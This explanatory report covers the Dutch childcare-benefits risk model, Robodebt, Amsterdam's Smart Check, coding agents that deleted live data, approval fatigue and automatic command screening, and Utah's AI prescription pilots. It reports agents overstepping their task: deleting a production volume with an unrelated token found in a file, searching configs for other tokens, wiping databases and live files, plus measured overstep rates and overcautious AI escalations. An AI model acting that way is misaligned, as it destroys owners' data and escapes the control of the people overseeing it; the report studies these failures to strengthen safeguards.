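| Benefit received | €13,500 | €5,000 |
| Parents' own share | €1,500 | €10,000 |
| Repayment in proportion to the mistake | €225 | €83 |
| Repayment under all-or-nothing recovery | €13,500 | €5,000 |

Under a proportionate rule, the low-income family would receive 90% of €14,750 instead of 90% of €15,000, so it would owe €225. All-or-nothing recovery makes the debt 60 times as large for both families, but the poorer one owes far more because it received more. If it made the same mistake three years in a row, it would owe €40,500.

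The size of the debt also made it harder to repay. Amnesty International reports that parents whom officials had labelled as fraudsters, and who owed more than €3,000, were also marked by default as having acted with intent or gross negligence. This barred them from paying in instalments. Both invented families owe more than that amount. Among the childcare applications the model selected, 12% led to a mark of intent or gross negligence, compared with 1% of the rent applications.

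In the simple model of harm at the start of this report, the rule multiplied severity by 60 without changing the error rate.

### The burden of proof and the right to appeal

The Dutch service required parents to prove that they were entitled to the benefit, so parents bore the risk that the evidence was incomplete. The ministry has admitted that the service itself sometimes lost their evidence. If the state had been required to prove that a parent was overpaid, a lost document would have meant that the parent kept the money.

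The law required officials to send a reminder before stopping a benefit for lack of documents. The Eerste Kamer study looked at 100 childcare cases in which officials stopped the benefit after the model selected the application. Officials had asked 92 of those parents for information, and 88 did not reply in full. Only six of the 88 got a reminder. In some procedures, the service stopped the benefit in the same letter that reminded the parent to reply.

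Amnesty International says parents who asked what was missing often got no answer. In the service's study, its own staff judged that 441 of 448 sampled request letters had clearly stated what the parent should send, though their involvement is a reason for caution. The two accounts may both be true, because a parent could get a clear first letter, send the documents, and then be unable to find out why the service rejected them.

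The 93,000 selected applications led to only 3,700 formal objections and 334 court appeals. Yet in a sample of 600 childcare cases selected by the model, 67 applicants objected or asked for a revision, and 46 of them succeeded. People with strong cases are more likely to object, so this does not mean that two-thirds of all decisions were wrong. But the success rate should still have worried a service that regarded its model as good at finding errors.

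The courts offered little protection either. Until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, agreed that the law required full repayment, so a parent could show that the mistake was tiny and still lose. An appeal checks a decision only if the person learns the reason for it, can afford to wait for the outcome, and reaches someone with the power to reduce the penalty. Many Dutch parents met none of these conditions. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions, but an official signed each decision in these cases.

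### The parents affected and their compensation

About 69,000 people applied for compensation, and the government has recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). Each recognised victim gets at least €30,000. The average is about €40,400, and the total paid by the end of 2025 was more than €1.7 billion, according to official answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026). The state has also cancelled or paid off many of the parents' debts.

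The authority often demanded tens of thousands of euros from a family, and sometimes much more. It reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 from one mother over eight benefit years, part of it rightly, according to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*. It also seized her wages, leaving her €1,359 of a gross monthly salary of about €3,718. She received €197,092 in compensation and said all of it went on debts. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for the harm to her three children as well. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti raised the ruling in parliament a week later (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026). The court treated the family as exceptional, so other children do not automatically have a claim.

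Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026) reports that every parent had received a standard assessment by February 2026, though about 7,400 were contesting theirs. Parents who lost more than the standard payment covers, such as a home or a job, can claim extra. More than 20,000 had done so by June 2026, according to Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's official publications site, but only about 3,300 had been paid by March. In September the foundation that most of them choose was handling about 300 claims a month. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* reports that the foundation needs to reach 675 a month to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027.

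The state may also have overcorrected. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people close to the process and internal emails, reported that at least 20,000 of the recognised parents were not really victims (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that senior officials and politicians had ignored warnings about this, and that the extra cases delayed help for the real victims. The government won't ask for the money back. It told parliament that it shared the unease, but that reassessing every parent would be unworkable and cause great distress (Officiële bekendmakingen).

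### How much of the harm came from the model

The strongest evidence that the model was a minor cause is the small overlap between the people it selected and the recognised victims. Of the more than 80,000 people it selected, about 5,500 were also recognised victims by January 2024, which is about 13% of the 43,000 recognised today. If NRC is right that only about 23,000 of those are genuine victims, the share could be as high as 24%. The overlap may be somewhat larger because recognition continued after that count. But the 5,500 also include some people selected only over their rent benefit and others who would have got into trouble anyway.

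At least one repayment demand came before the risk-scoring model, which did not exist until 2013. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) opens with Chermaine Leysner, a mother whom the authority told in 2012 to repay benefits going back to 2008.

Officials also did a great deal of harm through manual investigations. A special team looked for childcare agencies that organised fraud, and treated whole groups of their clients as suspects. In one case it classed 317 clients of an agency in Eindhoven as fraudsters even though visits to childminders had found no evidence of fraud. In another case, described by Amnesty International, a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led to an investigation of all 6,047 applicants with that nationality, which required only a database search.

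The benefits service also compared cases the model had selected with cases selected by a cruder rule, which picked parents with large benefits. It found no sign that officials treated the model's cases more harshly. Excluding people sampled because they were victims, 146 of the 500 parents in the model's group were recognised victims, compared with 145 of 500 in the other group.

This evidence is useful but narrow. The researchers deliberately took equal numbers of stopped, reduced, unchanged and increased benefits from each group, so the comparison can't show whether the model led to more cuts. Equal treatment also doesn't mean the treatment was fair, because officials applied the same harsh rule to everyone. One notable difference was that officials marked 39% of the model's childcare cases for manual review of every future change, against 31% of the others, so one flag could lead to more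 checks later.

The model influenced who was exposed to the rule. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among those it selected. The ministry points out that nationality alone could never put someone in the highest risk group, and that most of those selected would probably have stayed there if any single feature had been different. This is a weak defence, because it means the features overlapped so much that the same vulnerable people would still have been at the top of the list if nationality had been removed.

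More accurate risk scores could even have made things worse. Suppose officials check 1,000 parents at random and find small mistakes in 200 files, then check the 1,000 parents with the highest scores and find small mistakes in 650. If every parent who made a mistake must repay a full year's benefit, checking the highest scorers produces more than three times as many ruinous debts.

The law, the officials who enforced it and the courts that upheld it probably caused most of the financial harm. Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. The model's distinct effect was to direct a punishing system towards the people least able to cope with it, and to select them partly because of their nationality. Warnings from inside the service did not stop this. Sandra Palmen, an in-house lawyer who is now the state secretary in charge of compensation, reported in 2017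 that the service was acting unlawfully.

### Robodebt: similar harm without learning software

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran at full scale from 2016 to 2019, used no machine learning. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office held yearly totals. The scheme divided a person's yearly income by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight.

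Suppose a benefit of A$500 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. A woman is unemployed for 13 fortnights and correctly receives A$6,500. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the rest of the year, for a total of A$26,000. Averaging that total over the year gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. At that income she would have been due only A$50 a fortnight, so the scheme calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights and sends her a demand for A$5,850 that she does not owe.

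The calculation is correct only for people with steady earnings, but the people who need unemployment benefit are those who move in and out of work. Anyone could have found this error by hand, yet the government let the calculation create debts. As in the Netherlands, recipients had to disprove them, often with payslips from years earlier. The Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel".

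### Amsterdam's Smart Check: a model stopped after a pilot

The city of Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project in 2025. The city left nationality, age and gender out of the model, chose a design whose reasoning staff could inspect, and paid for outside advice. In early tests, the model still wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others. The developers adjusted the weight of the training examples until the gap had largely gone.

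In 2023 Amsterdam ran a three-month pilot on almost 1,600 real applications. The bias came back in a different form, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The city stopped the project that November, after spending about half a million euros.

With 1,600 applications, the number of wrong flags in any one group was small, so the new pattern of bias could partly be chance. Either way, the pilot did not show that the model was fairer and more effective than the city's existing process, which was the evidence the city had asked for.

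The tax authority had set no such test for its own model. It completed a data protection assessment only in March 2021, more than a year after it last used the model, and the ministry concedes that staff did not properly consider the overall pattern of results until late 2019. If the authority had run a pilot in 2013 and compared the selected parents with all applicants, it could have seen which groups the model selected disproportionately. The benefits service now works more like Amsterdam. In December 2024 it was running a second pilot of a new model for rent benefit before deciding whether to use it regularly. A pilot of the old model would not have changed the repayment rule, though. The rule changed only when the Council of State ruled in October 2019 that officials could weigh the size of the debt against the size of the mistake.

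## Coding agents that deleted live systems

Dutch officials signed each decision to stop a benefit, but a *coding agent* can carry out its own decisions within seconds. The agent is a language model with tools for reading and changing files, running commands and sending requests to other computers. A developer gives it a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a failed login. The model produces a command, other software runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is finished. Each use of a tool is a *tool call*.

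The damage a wrong command does depends on what the agent can reach. A *production system* is the live one, with real customers and their data. A *staging system* is a copy on which developers test changes, so mistakes there should do little harm. An *access token* is a string of characters that a program sends with a request to prove it has permission. The token works for whoever holds it, and the computer receiving it usually can't distinguish between a person, a script and an agent.

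### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and customers. The agent was Cursor, a widely used coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes how it happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

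The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume (the virtual disk that holds a database) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It did this with a token it found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token gave full access to the account. The agent sent a single deletion request, and Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation or checking for live data. This erased PocketOS's live data and the backups, which Railway stored on the same volume.

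The next morning, people arrived to collect their rental cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that customers could restrict a token to one project, or to one environment within it, such as staging. But Abdelwahab concedes that the set-up process didn't make this option obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

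Railway had also had a warning eleven days earlier, on 13 April, when another customer's volume disappeared. An employee explained in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, that a deletion sent through the company's API, the interface that programs use, was immediate and permanent. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it.

### What Railway recovered

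PocketOS got its data back. Tom's Hardware quotes Crane's 27 April announcement that Railway had recovered it, and Abdelwahab says the customer is running again with "all their data". The company was therefore without its recent records for about three days.

Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer in case of events such as a data centre fire. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made PocketOS's backups look unavailable on the website, but he does not specify which copy was used for the recovery. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Before the data was recovered, Crane also expected the billing records to take weeks to sort out. The recovery took three days, which was too late to help anyone waiting at a rental counter.

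### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and it generated a long apology that included "I violated every principle I was given". Crane presents this as an admission on the record, and much of the press coverage repeated it.

A language model writes an answer like this as it writes everything else, by producing text that fits the conversation so far. This conversation contained a list of rules, a disastrous command and a demand for an explanation, so an apology that goes through the rules one by one fits well, whatever led to the command. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* also advises caution about details that come from the chatbot itself.

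Abdelwahab reproduces the deletion command that appears in the apology, so the agent certainly sent it. The agent's claim to have broken every rule is doubtful. The rule against destruction that it quoted covers "git commands", and the agent did not use Git, a system for tracking versions of code, to delete the volume. The agent also wrote that it guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That may be true, but it can't be confirmed from the apology alone.

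A log of the files the agent opened and the commands it ran would be better evidence. Engineers could also repeat the task many times in a copy of the setup, changing one thing at a time, to see what makes a deletion more likely. Anthropic applies a similar principle when screening commands from its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the screening model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow a dangerous command.

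### Amazon's outage in December 2025

Four months before the PocketOS deletion, a coding agent took down part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. In the Financial Times article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, Rosner-Uddin (2026) reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own agent, change a system that customers used. According to four people familiar with the matter, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours.

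Amazon replied that the cause was not AI but misconfigured access controls, which it called user error. The outage affected one service, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The company also argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem.

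These accounts are compatible, since the Financial Times describes what the agent did with its access and Amazon explains why it had that access. Amazon is right that tighter permissions would have prevented the outage whatever plan the agent produced. But when Amazon compares the agent with other tools, it ignores how likely each is to make the mistake. An agent can come up with the deletion itself, whereas an ordinary script deletes an environment only if somebody wrote it to do so.

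Even someone who blames Kiro should support restricting permissions, the remedy that follows from Amazon's account, because engineers can do that immediately and nobody can yet guarantee a model's judgment. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that AI tools had the same permissions as human operators, with no mandatory review. Amazon later required peer review by a second engineer for production access.

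### How often agents do something irreversible

A well-known loss came before either of these. In July 2025 an agent from Replit, which offers coding tools online, destroyed more than 1,200 records, according to *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *AI Agent Guardrails That Work*, by danilchenko, notes that this happened during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software.

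Such losses have continued as models have improved. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes one from July 2026 involving Claude Opus 5. A developer had connected the agent directly to the live database of a personal website. The agent ran a command from Prisma, a database tool, that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command needs a scratch database, which it empties first, but the agent gave it the address of the live one. This reset all 22 tables, although the developer could restore most of the data from backups and other sources.

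Cases like these can't show how often agents cause damage, because nobody counts the tasks that went well. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 publicly reported incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. In 40% of the cases where the outcome was known, the owner could not fully recover the data. The true share is probably lower, because people are more likely to post about files they lost for good than about files they quickly restored.

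Companies' own counts of AI incidents depend on how they classify each failure, and they usually leave out near misses. Fortune (2026) reports that internal Amazon documents about failures on its shopping site first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, and that this reference later disappeared. Amazon says only one of those incidents involved AI, when an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Someone else might classify that incident differently. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team whose agents twice deleted tables from production systems with approval prompts switched off. The company recorded no security incident because the tables were temporary, but its controls would not have protected an important table from the same command.

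Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the broadest measurement, used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. About half of the calls were for software work. About 0.8% of all the calls, or some 8,000, appeared irreversible, but most of these were presumably intended, since the category includes sending an email to a customer. Anthropic could not see every safeguard its customers had.

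Qu and colleagues measured how often agents took unauthorised actions in 500 artificial scenarios. In one, the user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, but another is the only copy of the passwords for a production system, and three of the four agents tested deleted it. Across about 7,500 runs, agents overstepped their task between 0.2% and 27.7% of the time, depending on the agent and the model it used. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs within OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask, and in 27.7% within Claude Code.

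So the software around a model can matter more than the model. The rates don't apply to ordinary work, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke violations and also counted unauthorised reading of sensitive files. When people rechecked a sample, about a quarter of the runs marked as violations turned out not to be. The models are also several releases old. Nobody has yet published the share of real tasks in which an agent does something both unauthorised and irreversible, which is the figure a company would most like to have.

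### Where safeguards would have interrupted the deletion

PocketOS could have kept its data, or got it back much faster, if any one of several safeguards had been in place.

| Safeguard | Step it would have interrupted |
|---|---|
| Separating test and live systems | An agent working in staging finds a token that works in production |
| Least privilege | Railway accepts a token meant for web domains as permission to delete a volume |
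| A second person's approval | One request is enough to start the deletion |
| Delayed deletion | The volume disappears immediately |
| Independent backups | The recent backups disappear with the volume |

Working on a copy protects live files only if the copy is completely separate from them. In September 2026 a developer told a Claude Code agent to work on copies and leave the original files alone, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. The test copy contained 614 folders that were really links to the live files. When the agent cleaned up the copy, it followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes.

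*Least privilege* means giving a person or program only the permissions its current task needs. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) traces the principle to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder and applies it to agents that guess passwords or read stored credentials. For an agent, the principle has to cover every credential the agent can find, not just those the developer gives it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that developers design agents to look for another route when denied permission. That is useful when the other route is harmless, but at PocketOS it led the agent to somebody else's key. In a similar case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. Such a search is less likely to find a working token if tokens expire quickly and nobody leaves them in ordinary files.

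Delayed deletion gives people time to cancel wrong requests that get through. After the PocketOS loss, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to requests sent through the API. The delay still seemed to be in place in August 2026, when a customer, meirelon, complained in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that deletions weren't working, and learned that they were waiting out the 48 hours and that Railway had emailed a link for cancelling them. With this delay, Crane could have restored the volume on Friday afternoon, since he noticed the loss almost at once, but someone who didn't check until Monday would have been too late. A delay at the hosting company also doesn't help when an agent empties the tables inside a database, as in July 2026, because the volume is still there.

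A backup covers that case too, provided the agent's credentials can't delete it. The owner then loses at most the changes made since the last copy, which is a day's work if the copies are daily. As far as Crane knew, PocketOS's most recent copy outside the deleted volume was three months old. Backups and delays can't undo a leaked password or a sent message, so the owner has to limit the agent's access beforehand to prevent those.

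### Why written instructions are not enforcement

PocketOS had written safety rules into its project, and Cursor supplied others. Such rules are part of the text the model works from, so they only change which commands it is likely to produce. A permission check is a separate program that rejects a forbidden command whatever the model produces. Crane also concluded that the limits have to be in the token system and the API.

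Qu and colleagues found that instructions made Claude Code overstep less often. They gave it 76 tasks in two versions, identical except that one included a passage stating what the agent was allowed to do. Without the passage, it overstepped in 16% to 21% of runs, depending on the model. With the passage, it overstepped in 3.9% of runs for two models and in none for the third.

That is a large improvement for one paragraph of text, but the agent still exceeded a written limit in three of 76 runs (3.9%). By the rule of three, even the model with no failures could have a true failure rate of about 4%. The benefit was also much smaller, 2.6 percentage points, when the researchers tested one of the models on a more varied set of tasks. And an instruction can't protect files that the agent has mistaken for something else. The developer in September had told the agent to leave the originals alone,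 but it deleted them while cleaning up what looked like a test folder.

### Why approval prompts lose their value

Many coding agents can ask the user to approve each risky command before running it. Such a prompt could have stopped the PocketOS deletion if the user had read and understood the command. But people who see dozens of prompts a day stop reading them, and automation bias probably makes this worse. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity regard this approval fatigue as a core weakness of such prompts.

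Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic screening, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

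A tired reviewer also added little to the automatic check. Auto mode let 116 commands through, and the testers refused six of them, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the two had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16.

Anthropic wanted to make auto mode the default, so it had an interest in this result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing to lose, and a developer looking after a company's database might read more carefully. Still, the decline over a session is hard to explain unless people were paying less attention. In the commentary *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts don't work but points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison would prefer to run agents without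 access to anything that could do serious harm.

An earlier Anthropic test was less favourable to automatic screening: auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In the cases it missed, it usually classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

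Prompts would be more useful if they were fewer and more informative. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that running commands in a *sandbox*, an isolated area from which they can't affect anything else, cut the number of Claude Code prompts by 84%. The paper also notes that most prompts show only the raw command on a single line. Many developers would have approved the command that emptied the website's database in July 2026, because its name, "migrate diff", sounds like a harmless comparison. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone.

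Some tools go further and refuse certain commands. Prisma says its software now rejects the most destructive commands from any agent it detects until a person explicitly consents. Blocking specific commands helps less when the danger comes from the address the agent supplies, as with "migrate diff".

A company can also reserve human review for actions that nobody can undo. If an agent makes 500 tool calls a day and 0.8% are irreversible, the share in Anthropic's sample, a reviewer would have about four requests a day to examine, few enough to check which system each one affects and whether a recent backup exists. Some irreversible actions will look harmless and never reach the reviewer, so the company would still need delayed deletion and independent backups.

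The approval also has to come through a channel the agent can't use. One of Crane's suggestions, making the user type the volume's name before deleting it, doesn't meet this requirement because an agent can type the name as easily as a person can. Approval from a second engineer's account would meet it, unless someone has left that engineer's token in a file.

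## Utah's trial of AI that renews and issues prescriptions

Utah is granting authority in stages in its trials of AI that prescribes medicines. At first a doctor approves every prescription, then doctors check prescriptions the software has already sent, and eventually they check only a sample. Developers, by contrast, often give a coding agent broad access on the first day and find out later whether it was too much. OpenAI's trial of its April update limited the number of users rather than the software's authority.

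In the first trial, Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) described it on 6 January as the first state-approved US programme of its kind. The second trial began on 5 October 2026 and lets Nolla Health's AI issue new prescriptions for acne. Both companies work under *regulatory mitigation agreements*, contracts in which Utah promises not to enforce certain licensing rules for a limited time. Federal law still applies, but Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

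### What Doctronic's AI may renew

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets the terms of the trial. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

The agreement lists 192 eligible drugs, including contraceptives and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances, and Doctronic also left out injectables. But the original list contained several drugs that can do serious harm if the patient's condition has changed, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide.

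A request goes through five steps:

1. The patient opens an account and proves their identity through an outside service.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the name and reads the drug and dose.
3. The software looks up the patient's prescriptions in Surescripts, an electronic prescription network. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it refers the case to a doctor.
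4. The AI asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
5. The AI applies clinical guidelines and either recommends the renewal or refers the case to a doctor.

The AI must refer, or *escalate*, any case that is complex, falls outside the guidelines or contains conflicting information. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it to a Doctronic doctor if something looks wrong.

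### How the supervision shrinks

In phase one, which covers the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals itself and doctors review every decision afterward. In phase three, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The signed agreement counts 250 patients in total and requires a review of every phase-two decision. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the same numbers, but other reports differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* and Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* say that doctors review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two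 as a 10% sample. The state can amend the terms in writing, so phase two could still change before it starts.

The mistaken version would have been much safer, because doctors would have approved at least 250 renewals in advance in each of the list's nine drug classes, or at least 2,250 in total. Under the real terms, 250 patients are spread over 192 drugs. If 5% of them take blood thinners, phase one will include about 12 such patients. Even if the AI handled all 12 correctly, its failure rate for blood thinners could still be above 20%.

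Nolla's pilot has a similar structure with smaller numbers.

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew prescriptions from a list of about 190 drugs | Issue first prescriptions and renewals for eight acne medicines applied to the skin |
| Doctors approve in advance | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctors review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
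| Doctors review a sample afterwards | 5% to 10% a month | At least 10% |

Nolla's patients answer a medical questionnaire and scan their faces with an app, which scores the acne and selects a treatment. According to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*, the pilot accepts only adults with mild to moderate acne and excludes people who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems, among others. In the first stage, two doctors review each prescription.

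Accounts differ on how often the later reviews take place. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes daily reviews followed by a weekly sample. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes weekly reviews followed by a monthly sample of at least 10%.

Nolla's AI has the harder task because it decides whether to start treatment, while Doctronic's continues a treatment that a clinician chose. But Nolla's mistakes are likely to do less damage. The company's chief executive, Luis Wenus, told the Los Angeles Times that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. A patient who wrongly continues a blood thinner could bleed to death, so it is reasonable that Doctronic's early stages are longer.

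### The first five months

Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The company's founders were among the authors, and urgent care is a different task from renewing long-term medication. Letting the AI renew prescriptions by itself based on that evidence would have been premature. In phase one, the AI can instead be tested on renewals while a doctor still makes each decision.

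Utah published results from the first five months in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of requests, and doctors judged 31% of those escalations overcautious. For every 1,000 requests, this works out roughly as follows:

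| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first doctor agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| AI escalated, doctor agreed | 193 |
| AI escalated, doctor thought it overcautious | 87 |

The 97% agreement rate is inflated because a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had objected, so the second review could raise the rate but not lower it. If a second doctor had also reviewed the 655 approvals, they would probably have objected to some of them.

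The disputed cases also seem to contain real problems. The state attributes the gap between 91% and 97% to ordinary disagreement between reviewers, but the second doctor objected to about a third of the disputed cases. If the first doctor's objections had been random, the second doctor should have objected to about 9% of these cases, the same share as for any others. This suggests that the AI sometimes recommended a renewal without information that careful doctors would want. It doesn't mean that 22 in every 1,000 patients would have been harmed, since missing test results often turn out to be normal.

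Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases. They didn't approve everything, but they work for a company that needs good results to reach the next phase. They also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so if the AI never asked about a new symptom, both doctors could agree with a wrong decision. The American College of Physicians (2026) similarly argued in a letter to Utah's medical board that agreement rates alone don't establish safety, and that evaluators should also check whether the AI misses clinically significant problems.

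There is little independent evidence so far. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, said that neither the company nor the public had reported any serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. An outside team that tried to trick the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the Office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

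The absence of incidents is weak evidence of how the AI would perform alone, because a doctor approved every renewal. Fierce Healthcare reports that the pilot was still in phase one after seven months and that the state had begun an independent review. Phase one covers 250 patients, so the five-month results probably describe at most 250 patients. If the AI recommended renewal for 180 of them, the 91% figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

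### What the stages can prove

The rule of three gives the highest error rate that remains plausible if doctors find no serious errors in a stage.

| Patients without a serious error | Stages covered | Error rate could still be | Serious errors per 100,000 patients at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nolla's first | 3% | 3,000 |
| 250 | Doctronic's first | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 500 | Nolla's first two | 0.6% | 600 |
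| 1,250 | Doctronic's first two | 0.24% | 240 |

These limits assume that reviewers would recognise every serious error. If they recognise only half, each limit doubles, so the serious error rate could be as high as 2.4% even if reviewers found none in 250 cases.

The early stages can therefore detect common faults but can't show that serious ones are rare. This is acceptable in phase one, when a doctor still approves each prescription, but it matters more in the final phase, when after-the-fact review is weakest.

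Suppose Doctronic's AI handles 1,000 renewals a month, one of which contains a serious error, and doctors review a sample of 100. They have a 10% chance of reviewing the one with the error. After a year, with twelve such errors, there is a 28% chance that doctors have seen none of them. If they review only 5% of renewals, the lower figure in the agreement, that chance is 54%.

A percentage is also a poor way to set the sample size. If the AI handles 200 renewals a month and makes a serious error in 1% of them, a 10% sample has only about a 19% chance of including at least one of the two errors. At 10,000 renewals a month, a 10% sample would almost certainly include one. The sample is therefore least informative while the service is small, when the state most needs to learn about it. Requiring a minimum number of reviews each month would solve this. Doctors could also review every blood-thinner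 renewal and a smaller share of renewals for vitamin E, which is also on the list.

Even when the sample does include an error, a patient taking the wrong heart medicine may be in hospital before the monthly review.

### Measures without pass marks

Doctronic's agreement lists "benchmarks" that the company must measure but doesn't set a target number for any of them. In phase one, they are how often the AI approves a renewal, how often doctors agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Later phases add requests for a human doctor, patient satisfaction and speed. For some benchmarks, such as the AI's approval rate, it isn't clear whether a higher number would be better.

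The state can still refuse to let the pilot advance, and can end the agreement at any time for any reason. This discretion is useful because one alarming case might justify a halt even when the averages look good. But without a pass mark, officials can choose the standard after seeing the results, when the company and perhaps the state want the pilot to continue.

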